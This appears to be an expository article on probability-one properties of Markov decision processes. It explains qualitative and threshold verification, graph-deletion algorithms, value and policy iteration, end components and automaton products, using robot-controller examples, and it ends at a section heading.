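# Probability-One Properties of Markov Decision Processes and the Verification of Probabilistic Controllers

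## Markov decision processes and what "with probability one" means

A Markov decision process (MDP) models a system whose moves between states depend on both choice and chance. In each state, a controller picks one of the available actions, and each action has its own probability distribution over the possible next states. Richard Bellman and Ronald Howard studied MDPs in the 1950s for optimisation problems in operations research. Roboticists, economists and reinforcement learning researchers now use them too, as Baier, Größer and Ciesinski (2009) note in *Model Checking Linear-Time Properties of Probabilistic Systems*.

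Computer scientists also use MDPs for verification, which means proving that a system meets a stated requirement. Because the model includes chance, the proof has to be about a probability. A hospital might ask whether a delivery robot reaches its charging dock with probability at least 0.99. This is a threshold question, which many papers call quantitative. The hospital might instead ask whether the robot gets there with probability exactly one. Questions about whether a probability is exactly one, exactly zero or merely positive are called qualitative. Changing the requirement from 0.99 to 1 changes what the answer depends on and, for some kinds of model, whether any algorithm can find it.

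### The model and a small example

A finite MDP consists of a finite set of states, a non-empty set of available actions for each state, and a probability distribution over next states for each state and available action. "Markov" means that this distribution depends only on the present state and the chosen action. The support of a distribution is the set of outcomes with positive probability. The transition graph of an MDP has arrows from each state and available action to the states in the support of the corresponding distribution, but omits the probabilities.

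An example MDP has five states. A robot should reach a goal g, such as its charging dock, and there is also a pit x. Both states are absorbing, which means that a robot in either one stays there forever.

| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| s0 | try | g with probability 0.1, s0 with 0.9 |
| s0 | rush | g with probability 0.99, x with 0.01 |
| s1 | wait | s1 |
| s1 | jump | g with probability 0.5, x with 0.5 |
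| s2 | (only one) | s0 with probability 0.5, s1 with 0.5 |
| g, x | (only one) | the same state again |

State s0 could be the foot of a slippery ramp. With "try", the robot creeps upward but slides back to the foot with probability 0.9. With "rush", it takes the ramp at speed and goes over the edge with probability 0.01. In s1, it can stand still indefinitely or take an action that risks everything on a 50% chance. In s2, the only action leads to s0 or s1 at random.

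### Policies, runs and their probabilities

A run is a complete history of the system, an infinite sequence of states and actions in which each step has positive probability in the model. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It takes the history so far and returns a probability distribution over the actions available in the current state. A policy is also called a strategy, scheduler or adversary, and a controller implements one. "Always try" is memoryless, since it depends only on the current state, and deterministic, since it never randomises. "Toss a fair coin between try and rush" is memoryless but randomised. "Try three times, then rush" needs memory, but only enough to count to three.

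Fixing a policy removes all choice and turns the MDP into a Markov chain, a process in which the next state is always random with known probabilities. Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2011), in *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, build this chain by taking the finite histories themselves as states. A history is extended by one step with probability equal to the probability that the policy picks the action times the probability that the action leads to the new state. This chain is infinite, but under a memoryless policy all histories that end in the same state behave alike, so they can be merged to give a chain on the states of the MDP. Under the coin-tossing policy, for example, the robot goes from s0 to g with probability 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.545, to x with probability 0.005, and otherwise stays in s0. For "try three times, then rush", the merged chain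 has four copies of s0, one for each number of failed attempts, and the robot ends in the pit with probability 0.9³ × 0.01, about 0.0073.

The probability that a run begins with a given sequence of steps is the product of the probabilities of those steps. Under "always try", the robot slides back twice and then reaches g with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081. This is the probability of the set of all runs that start this way, which is called a cylinder. Carathéodory's extension theorem extends these probabilities uniquely to every set built from cylinders by taking complements and countable unions, which includes all the sets in this subject. In practice, one adds up the probabilities of disjoint cylinders and takes limits. The runs that reach g can be split by which attempt succeeds, so their total probability is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.9² × 0.1 + …, which equals one.

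The run on which the robot slides back for ever has probability zero. It begins with n failures for every n, so its probability is at most 0.9ⁿ for every n, and only zero satisfies all these bounds. The model still allows this run, because each slide is possible.

An event of probability zero can still happen, as a three-state chain from Forejt and colleagues shows. From the start state, the system always moves to a middle state. From there it returns to the start with probability 0.7 or moves to "success" with probability 0.3. From success it returns to the start or stays put, each with probability 0.5. They calculate that the system visits success with probability one, while the run that cycles through start, middle and success forever has probability zero. Every other run of this chain also has probability zero, because each includes infinitely many random steps, yet one of these runs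 must occur. Probability one is therefore a statement about sets of runs, and the standard term for it is "almost surely".

### Requirements as sets of runs

An objective formalizes a requirement as the set of infinite runs that satisfy it. A few objectives cover most requirements engineers have.

| Objective | A run is correct if it | Example for a robot |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability | visits a goal set at least once | Get to the charging dock. |
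| Safety | never visits a bad set | Never drive onto the stairs. |
| Büchi | visits a given set infinitely often | Keep coming back to the ward to collect samples. |
| coBüchi | visits a given set only finitely often | From some day on, never again need a person to free the wheels. |
| Parity | has an even number as the highest that it meets infinitely often | If faults keep recurring, visits to the repair bay must keep recurring too. |

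In the parity example, ordinary states have the number 0, fault states 1 and the repair bay 2. If the robot has infinitely many faults but only finitely many repairs, the highest recurring number is 1, which is odd, so the run is incorrect. If it has infinitely many repairs, the number is 2, and if both faults and repairs eventually stop, it is 0. Both numbers are even, so those runs are correct. Büchi objectives are the special case with only the numbers 1 and 2, and coBüchi objectives are the case with only 0 and 1 (Doyen and Guha, 2026, *Algorithm and Strategy Construction for Sure-Almost-Sure Stochastic Parity Games*). Some papers use the lowest recurring number instead of the highest, which makes no substantive difference. Parity objectives can express every omega-regular requirement, which is any requirement on infinite runs that a finite automaton can recognise. These include all requirements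 expressible in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until".

Reachability and safety are complements because a run fails to reach a set exactly when it stays outside that set for ever. Büchi and coBüchi objectives are also complements, as *Algorithms for Büchi Games* (2008) explains. Proving that a robot avoids the stairs with probability one therefore means proving that it reaches them with probability zero. A finite stretch of behaviour can confirm reachability or refute safety, but it can't decide a Büchi, coBüchi or parity objective, because replacing any finite beginning of a run with another doesn't affect whether the run meets the objective.

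Many tasks have a reach-avoid objective, which is to reach the goal set and never visit the bad set. In the five-state example, a robot that reaches g always meets this objective, because it can't have visited x before and it stays in g afterwards.

### Surely, almost surely, or with probability 0.99

Put the robot in s0 and ask for g. A policy meets a requirement surely if every possible run is correct, including runs that together have probability zero. No policy does this from s0, since "try" allows endless sliding and "rush" allows the pit. A policy meets the requirement almost surely if the correct runs have probability exactly one, and "always try" does. "Rush" meets a threshold of 0.99 and nothing higher. (Between a threshold and almost-sure success lies limit-sure success, where policies come as close to one as desired but perhaps none attains it.)

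Doyen and Guha illustrate the difference between "surely" and "almost surely" with a network that loses each message with a fixed probability p. A sender that repeats the message until it arrives succeeds almost surely, because the probability of k losses in a row is pᵏ, which shrinks to zero as k grows. It doesn't succeed surely, because the network could lose every copy.

A probability-one guarantee does not limit how long success takes. The cautious robot needs ten attempts on average to reach g, and it needs 44 to reach g with the probability of 0.99 that "rush" achieves in a single step. If the 0.1 in the model is replaced by 0.001, "always try" still succeeds almost surely, but it takes a thousand attempts on average. In any finite MDP, the answer to a qualitative question about these objectives depends only on the transition graph, so Doyen and Guha specify their models without any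 numbers. The answer to a threshold question can change with a small change in the probabilities. For example, "rush" fails the threshold of 0.99 if its true success rate is 0.985.

Probability-one guarantees can be combined without loss. If a policy meets each requirement in a finite or countably infinite list almost surely, it also meets all of them together almost surely, because the failure probabilities are all zero and so is their sum. Guarantees with a threshold below one can weaken when combined. For example, a robot that takes an independent 1% risk every day has a probability of only about 0.37 of getting through a hundred days.

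Sure and almost-sure requirements can also be combined, with the strict one reserved for what is critical. From s0, "always try" surely avoids the pit and almost surely reaches the goal. Such combinations sometimes require a more complicated policy. In one MDP that Doyen and Guha discuss, the controller must surely visit one of two states, c or d, infinitely often, and almost surely visit d only finitely often. It can go to d whenever it chooses, but reaching c depends on chance. The controller can meet both requirements by trying for c for longer and longer stretches before each fallback to d. The fallbacks then become so unlikely that infinitely many of them occur with probability zero, while a run that keeps failing to reach c still visits d infinitely often. No finite memory suffices for this policy, because the controller has to keep count of ever longer stretches.

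### Every policy, some policy, or this one

The statement "the robot reaches g with probability one" is incomplete until we say which policies it covers. If the policy is already fixed, for instance because a controller has been trained and frozen, the statement is about a single Markov chain. If that policy chooses "rush" in s0, the robot reaches g from s0 with probability 0.99.

Verification in the strict sense requires the claim to hold for every policy. This suits models in which the designer does not control the choices. Forejt and colleagues mention environments whose behaviour is unknown, the order in which concurrent processes run, and details the modeller has left open. The analysis then covers the worst case. A typical query, given in the language of the verification tool PRISM in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021), is whether a robot reaches its goal within ten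 steps with probability at least 0.8 under every policy.

Synthesis is the best-case problem of determining whether some policy meets the requirement and, if so, finding one. Here the controller makes the choices. The winning region is the set of all situations from which some policy succeeds with probability one. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025) describes a clear shift in recent years from verifying fixed systems towards synthesising controllers that are correct by construction, and cites a long-term project with mobile robots in offices and care homes as an example from robotics.

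The answer can change depending on whether a requirement must hold under some policy or under every policy. From s0 some policy reaches g with probability one, so synthesis succeeds. Verification of the same requirement fails because "rush" is among the policies. Verification of the 0.99 threshold succeeds because a robot can rush at most once, and one that never rushes keeps trying until it reaches g. A positive synthesis result therefore guarantees the requirement only for the policy that the algorithm found, not for a different controller running on the same robot. If a controller and an adversary both make choices, the model is a stochastic game rather than an MDP.

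### Where the questions came from

Probability-one questions came first. They arose from randomised distributed algorithms, in which processes toss coins to break ties and an unpredictable scheduler decides who moves next. Hart, Sharir and Pnueli (1983), in *Termination of Probabilistic Concurrent Programs*, gave conditions for such processes to reach a set of goal states almost surely under every fair schedule. The conditions apply to finite state spaces, can be checked by machine, and depend only on which transitions are possible. Vardi (1985), in *Automatic Verification of Probabilistic Concurrent Finite-State Programs*, and Pnueli and Zuck (1986), in *Probabilistic Verification by Tableaux*, extended the work to temporal logic requirements, counting a program as correct if it met its specification with probability one even under the worst scheduler. A practical reason for this standard,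 as Chatterjee, de Alfaro and colleagues (2009) point out in *Qualitative Logics and Equivalences for Probabilistic Systems*, is that anyone who accepts a lower probability has to justify how much failure is acceptable, which is seldom easy. For a lossy channel or an airbag, though, some failure is unavoidable, and what matters is how likely it is. Thresholds in temporal logic followed in the 1990s, and Bianco and de Alfaro (1995), in *Model checking of probabilistic and nondeterministic systems*, gave algorithms for systems with both chance and choice that run in time polynomial in the size of the system. However, *Concurrent Probabilistic Programs* (1985) had already presented methods for computing the worst-case probability of termination, with probability one as a special case.

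On a finite MDP whose controller sees the state, both threshold and probability-one questions can be decided in time polynomial in the size of the model. If the controller sees only signals instead of the state, no algorithm can decide every threshold question. Probability-one questions remain decidable for reachability and safety, but not for every omega-regular requirement.

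## Checking reachability and safety on a finite model

To find out whether some policy reaches a goal with probability one, it is enough to delete parts of the transition graph until nothing more has to go. Start by making every goal state absorbing, since what happens after success doesn't matter. If there are bad states to avoid on the way, make them absorbing too, so that a robot that enters one can never reach the goal. Then repeat two steps:

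1. Find all states from which no path leads to the goal.
2. Delete them, together with every action that may lead to a deleted state and every state that has no actions left. Carry on until no such action or state remains.

Once step 1 finds nothing, the states that are left form the winning region.

In the five-state example with goal g, the first pass finds that only x, the pit, has no path to g. Deleting x also deletes "rush" and "jump", because both may lead there. State s0 keeps "try" and s1 keeps "wait". In the second pass, s1 no longer has a path to g, since a robot there can only stand still. The only action of s2 may lead to s1, so deleting s1 also deletes that action and s2. In the third pass, "try" still leads from s0 to g, so the pass deletes nothing. The winning region consists of s0 and g.

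A single pass would have given the wrong answer, because s1 and s2 both have paths to g in the original graph. The highest probability of reaching g is 1 from s0 and 0.5 from s1, where the robot's best option is to jump. From s2 it is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The loop treats a state with probability 0.75 the same way as a state with probability 0, without computing either probability.

Each pass takes time proportional to the number of transitions, m, and every pass but the last deletes at least one of the n states, so the total time is at most proportional to n·m. *Symbolic Algorithms for Qualitative Analysis of Markov Decision Processes with Büchi Objectives* (Chatterjee, Joglekar and colleagues, 2011) gives an algorithm that takes time proportional to m·√m and also runs on decision diagrams, a compact encoding for graphs too large to list state by state. The algorithm is for Büchi objectives,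 but it also covers reachability, since a run that visits an absorbing goal once visits it infinitely often. Forejt and colleagues and Baier and colleagues write the basic loop differently but get the same result. They grow a set of states backwards from the goal, inside a candidate region that shrinks from pass to pass.

### Why the probabilities drop out

The proof has to show that no policy wins from a deleted state and that some policy wins from every state that is left.

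We first show that each deletion is correct, assuming that all earlier ones were. A policy that wins with probability one can't use an action that may lead to a deleted state, because from there it would fail with positive probability. It can therefore use only the remaining actions. If those give a state no path to the goal, or if the state has no actions left, then no policy wins from it with probability one, so deleting it is correct.

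Each remaining state has a path to the goal through the remaining actions, and those actions lead only to remaining states. Let the policy always choose an action that begins a shortest path to the goal. Let n be the length of the longest of these shortest paths, and let p be the smallest positive transition probability in the model. From any remaining state, the run follows a shortest path to the goal with probability at least c = pⁿ, which takes at most n steps. If it has not reached the goal by then, it is still in a remaining state, so the same bound holds for the next n steps. The probability of missing the goal in k successive blocks of n steps is therefore at most (1 − c)ᵏ. This bound tends to zero as k grows, so the policy reaches the goal with probability one.

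For "always try" from s0, n is 1 and c is 0.1, so the bound is 0.9ᵏ. The probabilities determine how large c is, but the proof works for any positive c.

In their work on qualitative logics, Chatterjee and colleagues count this insensitivity to the size of positive probabilities as a practical advantage, because engineers often know transition probabilities only roughly. But a single missing transition can overturn a probability-one answer, even if it would hardly affect a threshold answer. Suppose that "try" sends the robot over the edge once in a billion attempts, and that the model leaves this transition out. With the transition included, the loop would delete "try" along with "rush", leaving only g, but the highest probability of reaching g from s0 would still be about 0.99999999.

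The argument relies on the model being finite, which ensures that the shortest paths have a maximum length and the positive probabilities have a minimum. In an infinite model, paths can grow without limit or probabilities can shrink towards zero, so there may be no single positive c that works for every state, and then the proof fails. The argument does not depend on the exact probabilities, so it also works against an adversary who chooses new ones at every step, provided that they stay above a fixed positive bound.

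The policy in the proof is memoryless and deterministic, and it wins from every state in the region, so memory and randomisation cannot enlarge the region. The policy needs the distances, however. If s0 also had a "wait" action, the loop would keep it because waiting leads to no bad state, but a robot that always chose it would never reach the target.

The region, the policy and the distances together form a proof that a simple program can check. For each state outside the goal, the chosen action must lead only to states in the region, and at least one of its outcomes must be closer to the goal. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, define certificates of this sort for reachability probabilities in general, including probability one. They proved the certificates sound in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL and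 generated a verified checker from the proof, so users don't have to trust the much larger program that computes the answer.

### Safety, and success on every run

Checking safety requires only the deletion step, not the search for paths to a goal. The procedure deletes the bad states, then repeatedly deletes every action that may lead to a deleted state and every state with no actions left, until nothing changes. If the robot only has to avoid the pit, the procedure deletes x, "rush" and "jump" and keeps the other four states. A robot in s1 is safe as long as it stands still.

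On these models, a policy that is safe with probability one is safe on every possible run. If a possible run enters a bad state, it does so after finitely many steps. The probability of those steps is a product of finitely many positive numbers, so it is positive, and the probability of safety is therefore less than one.

Reachability is different because a run may miss the goal only in the limit, as when the robot slides back forever. We can find the states from which the robot can reach g on every run by starting with g and repeatedly adding any state that has an action whose outcomes all lie in the set already. In the example, this adds nothing, so g is the only surely winning state. Chatterjee and colleagues describe the difference as one between two readings of the same model. In the stricter reading, a second player replaces chance and picks each outcome, so it can make the robot slide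 back every time.

Together, the two results show that a policy that wins a reach-avoid objective with probability one reaches the goal almost surely and avoids the bad states on every possible run.

### Probability zero, and claims about every policy

The highest probability of reaching a set is zero exactly when no path leads there. If there is a path, a policy that follows it succeeds with positive probability. To show that the robot can never enter some area, whatever the controller does, an engineer only has to search the graph backwards from that area.

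The lowest probability of reaching the set is zero exactly when some policy can stay out of it for ever, and the safety procedure finds the states where this is possible. With g as the bad state, the procedure deletes g, then both actions of s0, then s0, then the only action of s2, and then s2. It also deletes "jump". The remaining states are s1, where the robot can wait for ever, and x.

Every policy reaches g with probability one exactly when no path leads from the starting state to a state like s1 or x, where a policy can avoid g forever. If there is such a path, a policy can follow it with positive probability and then avoid g. If there is none, every policy has a probability of at least some fixed c > 0 of reaching g within a fixed number of steps, so the bound (1 − c)ᵏ applies again. In the example, only g meets this condition as a starting state, but s0 would too if the designer removed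 "rush".

| State | Lowest probability of reaching g | Highest probability of reaching g |
|---|---|---|
| s0 | 0.99 | 1 |
| s1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| s2 | 0.495 | 0.75 |
| g | 1 | 1 |
| x | 0 | 0 |

Graph searches settle every 0 and 1 in this table. The other four entries take arithmetic.

### Thresholds: linear programs and value iteration

Write v(s) for the highest probability of reaching the goal from state s. It is 1 at the goal and 0 where no path to the goal exists. Anywhere else, it equals the best that any action offers, where the worth of an action is the average of v over its possible next states. These are the Bellman equations. To solve them by linear programming, replace each maximum by one inequality per action and make the sum of the values as small as possible. With v(g) = 1 and v(x) = 0, the example becomes: minimise v(s0) + v(s1) + v(s2) subject to

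- v(s0) ≥ 0.1 + 0.9·v(s0), from "try"
- v(s0) ≥ 0.99, from "rush"
- v(s1) ≥ v(s1), from "wait"
- v(s1) ≥ 0.5, from "jump"
- v(s2) ≥ 0.5·v(s0) + 0.5·v(s1)

The constraint from "try" simplifies to v(s0) ≥ 1, and the solution is 1, 0.5 and 0.75.

The program has to minimise because the Bellman equations can have more than one solution. The equation for s1 sets v(s1) to the larger of v(s1) and 0.5, so every number from 0.5 to 1 satisfies it. This is a counterexample to the statement by Baier and colleagues that the equations have a unique solution once states without a path to the goal are fixed at zero. Forejt and colleagues correctly take the least solution. The true probabilities are the smallest numbers between 0 and 1 that satisfy the inequalities. Any numbers that satisfy them are at least the probability of success within zero steps, and if this holds for k steps, the inequalities extend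 it to k + 1.

Linear programs can be solved in time polynomial in their size, counting the digits of the probabilities. Threshold questions on a finite MDP can therefore also be answered in polynomial time, by computing v and comparing it with 0.99. A claim about every policy requires the lowest probabilities instead, which are found by reversing the inequalities and maximising. In this case the graph search has to come first, or the answer may be wrong. Without it, the reversed constraints would allow any value up to 0.5 for s1, so maximising would return 0.5, when the true value is 0 because the robot can wait forever.

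In practice, few tools solve the linear program. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) reports that linear programming often performs worse than other methods on models with more than a few thousand states. PRISM and Storm, another widely used model checker, use variants of value iteration by default. Value iteration starts with 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, then repeatedly recomputes each state's value from its successors' values. After k rounds, a state's value is the highest probability of reaching the goal within k steps. For s0, the values are 0.99, 0.991, 0.9919 and so on. Each round closes a tenth of the remaining gap to 1, so the values never reach 1.

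It is hard to know when to stop iterating. Traditionally, tools stopped when every value changed by less than a small tolerance, but Forejt and colleagues stress that this doesn't guarantee a result within that tolerance of the true value. For example, a state's only action might succeed with probability 0.001 and otherwise change nothing. The state's computed value is 0.001 after one round and 0.001999 after two. With a tolerance of 0.001, the computation would stop after the second round and return about 0.002, although the true probability of eventually succeeding is 1.

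Brázdil and colleagues recount that popular model checkers had no sound stopping rule until about a decade ago. Interval iteration supplied one by running a second sequence of values downwards from 1 and stopping when the upper and lower values are close enough. On its own, the upper sequence can get stuck. At s1 it starts at 1, and "wait" keeps it there, since the larger of 1 and 0.5 is 1. To prevent this, interval iteration first collapses each end component, a part of the model in which a policy can stay for ever, into a single state. *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) presents another way to get upper bounds, using the probability that a run could still reach the target after k steps.

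Policy iteration, a third method, starts with any memoryless deterministic policy, computes that policy's probabilities, switches to a different action wherever this is strictly better, and repeats. If the robot starts with "rush" in s0 and "wait" in s1, the values are 0.99 and 0. "Try" gives 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.991 in s0 and "jump" gives 0.5 in s1, so both choices change. The new values are 1 and 0.5, and no further switch improves them.

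Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues note in *The revised practitioner’s guide to MDP model checking algorithms* (2026) that policy iteration and value iteration generally need exponential time in the worst case, yet most entrants in tool competitions use value iteration. The worst case is a poor guide to typical models. In tests by Forejt and colleagues, value iteration took 70,681 rounds on a randomised consensus protocol with 166,016 states, but 825 on a wireless network protocol with almost ten times as many states.

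Rounding also causes errors. In experiments on certificates for reachability, interval iteration in ordinary floating-point arithmetic produced many invalid certificates. Rounding in the safe direction and damping the updates helped. Between them, exact policy iteration and the best floating-point variant produced valid certificates for 396 of 447 benchmark problems.

### Why tools search the graph first

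Model checkers therefore run graph searches first and then compute the remaining values numerically. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* describes this order for the temporal logic requirements that PRISM accepts, and Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, follow it in a short program that solves MDPs by linear programming. Forejt and colleagues give three reasons for searching first: the numerical methods often need the states of value 0 as input, identifying the states of value 0 and 1 by an exact method reduces rounding errors, and fewer states are left for the numerical computation.

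In the example, the searches fix s0 and g at 1 and x at 0, which leaves s1 and s2. Value iteration then gives their exact values, 0.5 for s1 after one round and 0.75 for s2 after two. Without the searches, the value of s0 would approach 1 without ever reaching it, and the value of s2 would approach 0.75 in the same way.

The searches are the only computation needed for a probability-one question. Value iteration could not replace them, because if it gives a value of 0.999999 after many rounds, the true probability could still be either 1 or slightly less.

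### The missing deadline

A probability-one guarantee may be worth little without a deadline. Suppose that a robot completes a task only after n successes in a row, that each attempt succeeds with probability one half, and that any failure sends it back to the beginning. The robot completes the task with probability one, after an average of E(n) attempts. It first needs n − 1 successes in a row, which takes E(n − 1) attempts on average. It then makes one more attempt, and half the time it has to start again. So E(n) = E(n − 1) + 1 + ½·E(n), which gives E(n) = 2·E(n − 1) + 2. Since E(1) = 2, the solution is E(n) = 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2. For n = 30, the robot needs 2,147,483,646 attempts on average, or about 68 years at one attempt per second.

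The model for n = 30 has only 31 states, and the graph algorithm finishes in one pass. Value iteration without the graph search would be impractical, because its value after k rounds is the probability of success within k attempts. After a million rounds, the value at the start would still be below 0.001. Value iteration has an exponential worst case because of small models like this one.

The objection is right about what probability one means, but on a finite model the proof also bounds the average waiting time. Each block of n steps succeeds with probability at least c, so the average number of blocks is at most 1 + (1 − c) + (1 − c)² + … = 1/c, and the average number of steps is at most n/c. For the coin-tossing robot, the bound is 30 × 2³⁰, or about 32 billion steps, which is about 15 times the true average. Every state in the winning region therefore has a policy that reaches the goal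 in finite average time. To calculate the bound, the engineer needs a positive lower bound on the nonzero transition probabilities, but not their exact values.

The exact average comes from equations like those for v, except that each step adds one and the lowest average replaces the highest probability. For "try" in s0, the equation is e = 1 + 0.9·e, so e = 10. A run that never reaches the goal counts as taking infinitely long, which is the usual convention according to Chatterjee and colleagues. The lowest average time is then finite exactly for the states in the winning region. "Rush" has an infinite average, even though it gets the robot to g in one step 99% of the time. A finite average also gives a probabilistic deadline, since a run takes more than a hundred times the average with probability at most 1%.

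If a requirement must hold under every policy, one computes the highest average instead. Volk and colleagues compute both the lowest and highest averages for a children's board game in which the players try to pick all the fruit before a raven arrives. Their model has about 22,500 states. The lowest average length of a game is 20.88 rounds and the highest is 22.34. The players' highest possible probability of winning is 0.6314.

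If there is a deadline, the requirement should include it. In exactly k rounds, value iteration computes the highest probability of reaching the goal within k steps, so there is no need to decide when to stop iterating. The best policy may have to count steps and may lack the probability-one guarantee. With ten steps to get from s0 to g, "always try" succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, about 0.65. Trying nine times and rushing on the last step succeeds with probability 0.996, but the robot ends up in the pit with probability 0.004.

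## Requirements on endless behaviour: end components and automata

A patrol robot's task never ends, unlike that of a robot that only has to reach its charging dock. Suppose a robot guards a building with a hall, two rooms A and B, and a stairwell C. It must visit both A and B infinitely often and never enter C.

| Location | Action | Next location |
|---|---|---|
| hall | left | A with probability 0.8, hall with 0.2 |
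| hall | right | B with probability 0.9, hall with 0.1 |
| A | back | hall |
| A | shortcut | B with probability 0.95, C with 0.05 |
| B | back | hall |
| C | back | hall |

Apart from avoiding C, success depends only on what the robot keeps doing in the long run. In a finite MDP, the states and actions that recur forever form, with probability one, a part of the model called an end component. Once an engineer has found the end components in which the requirement holds, the only remaining question is a reachability problem: whether the robot can get to one of them with probability one.

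### End components

Bansal and Singh (2025), in *INTERLEAVE*, define an end component as a non-empty set of states together with a non-empty set of available actions for each of them, subject to two conditions:

1. None of these actions may lead out of the set.
2. From every state in the set, a path that uses only these actions leads to every other state in it.

Under a policy that uses only these actions, the process stays inside for ever and can get from any state to any other. The hall and A form an end component with the actions "left" and "back", and so do the hall and B with "right" and "back". In the five-state example with the ramp and the pit, s1 forms an end component with "wait". State s0 doesn't form one with "try", because "try" may lead to g.

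A model can have exponentially many end components, but if two of them share a state, their union is also an end component. Each state therefore lies in at most one maximal end component (MEC), and a model with n states has at most n MECs. The patrol model has one MEC, which contains all four locations and all six actions, since even C leads back to the hall.

### What recurs for ever

Under any policy, with or without memory, the states and actions that a run uses infinitely often form an end component with probability one. To prove this, one checks the two conditions for an end component.

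Suppose that whenever the robot takes a certain action in s, it moves to t with probability p > 0, whatever has happened before. From any point in a run, the probability that it takes the action in s k more times without moving to t is at most (1 − p)ᵏ, which tends to zero as k grows. So the runs that take the action in s infinitely often but visit t only finitely often have probability zero. A finite model has only finitely many combinations of s, action and t, so the set of all such runs also has probability zero. On every other run, if an action is taken infinitely often in a state, each of its possible outcomes occurs infinitely often, which is the first condition.

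The second condition holds because, from some point on, the run takes only recurring actions. If s and t both recur, the run visits s after that point and visits t later. The part of the run between these two visits is a path from s to t that uses only recurring actions.

Different runs under the same policy can end up in different end components. For example, a robot could toss a coin at the start and then patrol only A or only B. The states and actions that a run uses infinitely often form an end component almost surely, but not in every run. The run that slides back down the ramp for ever uses s0 and "try" infinitely often, and these do not form an end component, but this run has probability zero.

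Conversely, a policy can make every state of an end component recur by choosing at random among the component's actions, giving each a positive probability. In the resulting Markov chain, every state has a path to every other. Chatterjee and colleagues, in their work on symbolic algorithms, recall the standard result that every state of such a finite chain recurs with probability one.

### Good end components

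Whether a run satisfies a Büchi, coBüchi or parity objective depends only on which states it visits infinitely often. An end component is good if every run that visits exactly its states infinitely often satisfies the objective. Some policy satisfies the objective with probability one if and only if some policy reaches the union of the good end components with probability one.

To see this, take a policy that meets the objective with probability one. Almost all its runs meet the objective and have an end component as their recurring part. That component must be good, so the run has entered the union. Conversely, a policy that reaches the union can then choose randomly among the actions of the good component it has entered, so that every state of that component recurs.

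The same argument shows that the highest probability of meeting the objective equals the highest probability of reaching the union. Threshold questions about endless behaviour therefore also reduce to reachability, and for a finite MDP they can be answered in polynomial time. Brázdil and colleagues give this kind of reduction, which also works for LTL and long-run average rewards, as a reason why reachability is of special interest.

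The search for good components differs slightly between objectives:

- For a Büchi objective, mark every MEC that contains a target state. Smaller components need no check, because any good one lies inside a marked MEC.
- For a coBüchi objective, run the safety procedure to delete the bad states and every action that may lead to them. All MECs of the remaining model are good.
- For a parity objective, go through the even numbers. For each even number d, delete all states with higher numbers in the same way, and mark the MECs of the remaining model that contain a state with number d.

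The deletions are necessary because a bad MEC can contain a good component. In the patrol model, if C has the number 3, B has 2, and the hall and A have 1, the objective requires the robot to visit B infinitely often and C only finitely often. The whole model is a single MEC, and it is bad because its highest number, 3, is odd. For d = 2, the procedure deletes C and "shortcut", leaving an end component that is good because it contains B. Chatterjee and colleagues note that the number of Büchi computations needed for a parity objective is proportional to how many different numbers it uses, and that a deterministic memoryless policy always suffices.

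A single Büchi objective does not require MECs. The deletion loop for reachability is enough, provided the target states keep their own actions instead of becoming absorbing. When the loop stops, every remaining state has a path to the target and no remaining action leads outside, so the robot can keep returning to the target for ever.

If a robot has to visit each of several sets of states infinitely often, one looks for MECs that contain a state from every set. This takes little longer than finding the MECs. Requiring the robot to visit each set only at least once makes the problem much harder. *Model and Objective Separation with Conditional Lower Bounds* (Chatterjee, Dvořák and colleagues, 2016) lists the probability-one version as PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. The order of visits matters here because the robot may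 pass through doors that lock behind it, whereas inside an end component it can always return to a room it has missed.

### From a formula to an automaton

Some requirements also concern the order of events, such as "after each visit to A, go to B before returning to A". Checking them requires a record of what has happened so far, which an automaton adds to the model.

In LTL, the patrol requirement is "always eventually A, and always eventually B, and always not C". The following automaton reads the robot's location after every step and updates its own state.

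| Automaton state | Reads hall | Reads A | Reads B | Reads C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seek A | seek A | seek B | seek A | failed |
| seek B | seek B | seek B | done | failed |
| done | seek A | seek B | seek A | failed |
| failed | failed | failed | failed | failed |

The automaton accepts a run if it enters "done" infinitely often, which happens exactly when the robot visits A and B infinitely often and never visits C.

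Each state of the product of the MDP and the automaton is a pair consisting of a location and an automaton state. The location determines the available actions and their probabilities. When the robot moves, the automaton reads the new location and updates its state. If the robot takes "right" in (hall, seek B), the next pair is (B, done) with probability 0.9 and (hall, seek B) with probability 0.1. The automaton never blocks or alters a move, so each policy for the MDP corresponds to a policy for the product with the same probabilities. In the product, the LTL requirement becomes the Büchi objective of visiting pairs with "done" infinitely often.

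There are 16 pairs, of which the robot can reach nine from (hall, seek A). Four of them contain "failed", and no action leads from these to the other five, which are:

- (hall, seek A)
- (hall, seek B)
- (A, seek B)
- (B, done)
- (B, seek A)

The only action that may lead from these five pairs to a failed pair is "shortcut" in (A, seek B). Without that action, the five pairs form a MEC, which is good because it contains (B, done). The starting pair is in this MEC, so the robot can meet the requirement with probability one. A suitable policy is to go left in (hall, seek A), right in (hall, seek B), and back from both rooms.

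This policy is memoryless on the product but not in the building, since in the hall the robot has to know which room comes next. The automaton state provides this one bit of memory. A deterministic robot without memory would always turn the same way in the hall. It would then visit only one of the rooms infinitely often or, if it always went left and took the shortcut from A, enter C sooner or later with probability one. (A memoryless robot that tosses a coin in the hall would succeed.)

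Suppose the door from A to the hall locks, so that "shortcut" is the only way out of A. The robot then has a 5% risk of entering C on every round. Deleting "shortcut" leaves (A, seek B) without actions, so that pair is deleted too, along with the action "left" in the hall. The only remaining MEC outside the failed pairs consists of (hall, seek A) and (B, seek A), and it doesn't contain "done". The highest probability of meeting the requirement therefore drops from 1 to 0. With an unavoidable recurring risk, a requirement like this one can't meet any positive probability threshold. A robot that takes the shortcut every round avoids C for 14 rounds with a probability of about 0.49, and forever with probability 0.

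### Why the automaton must not guess

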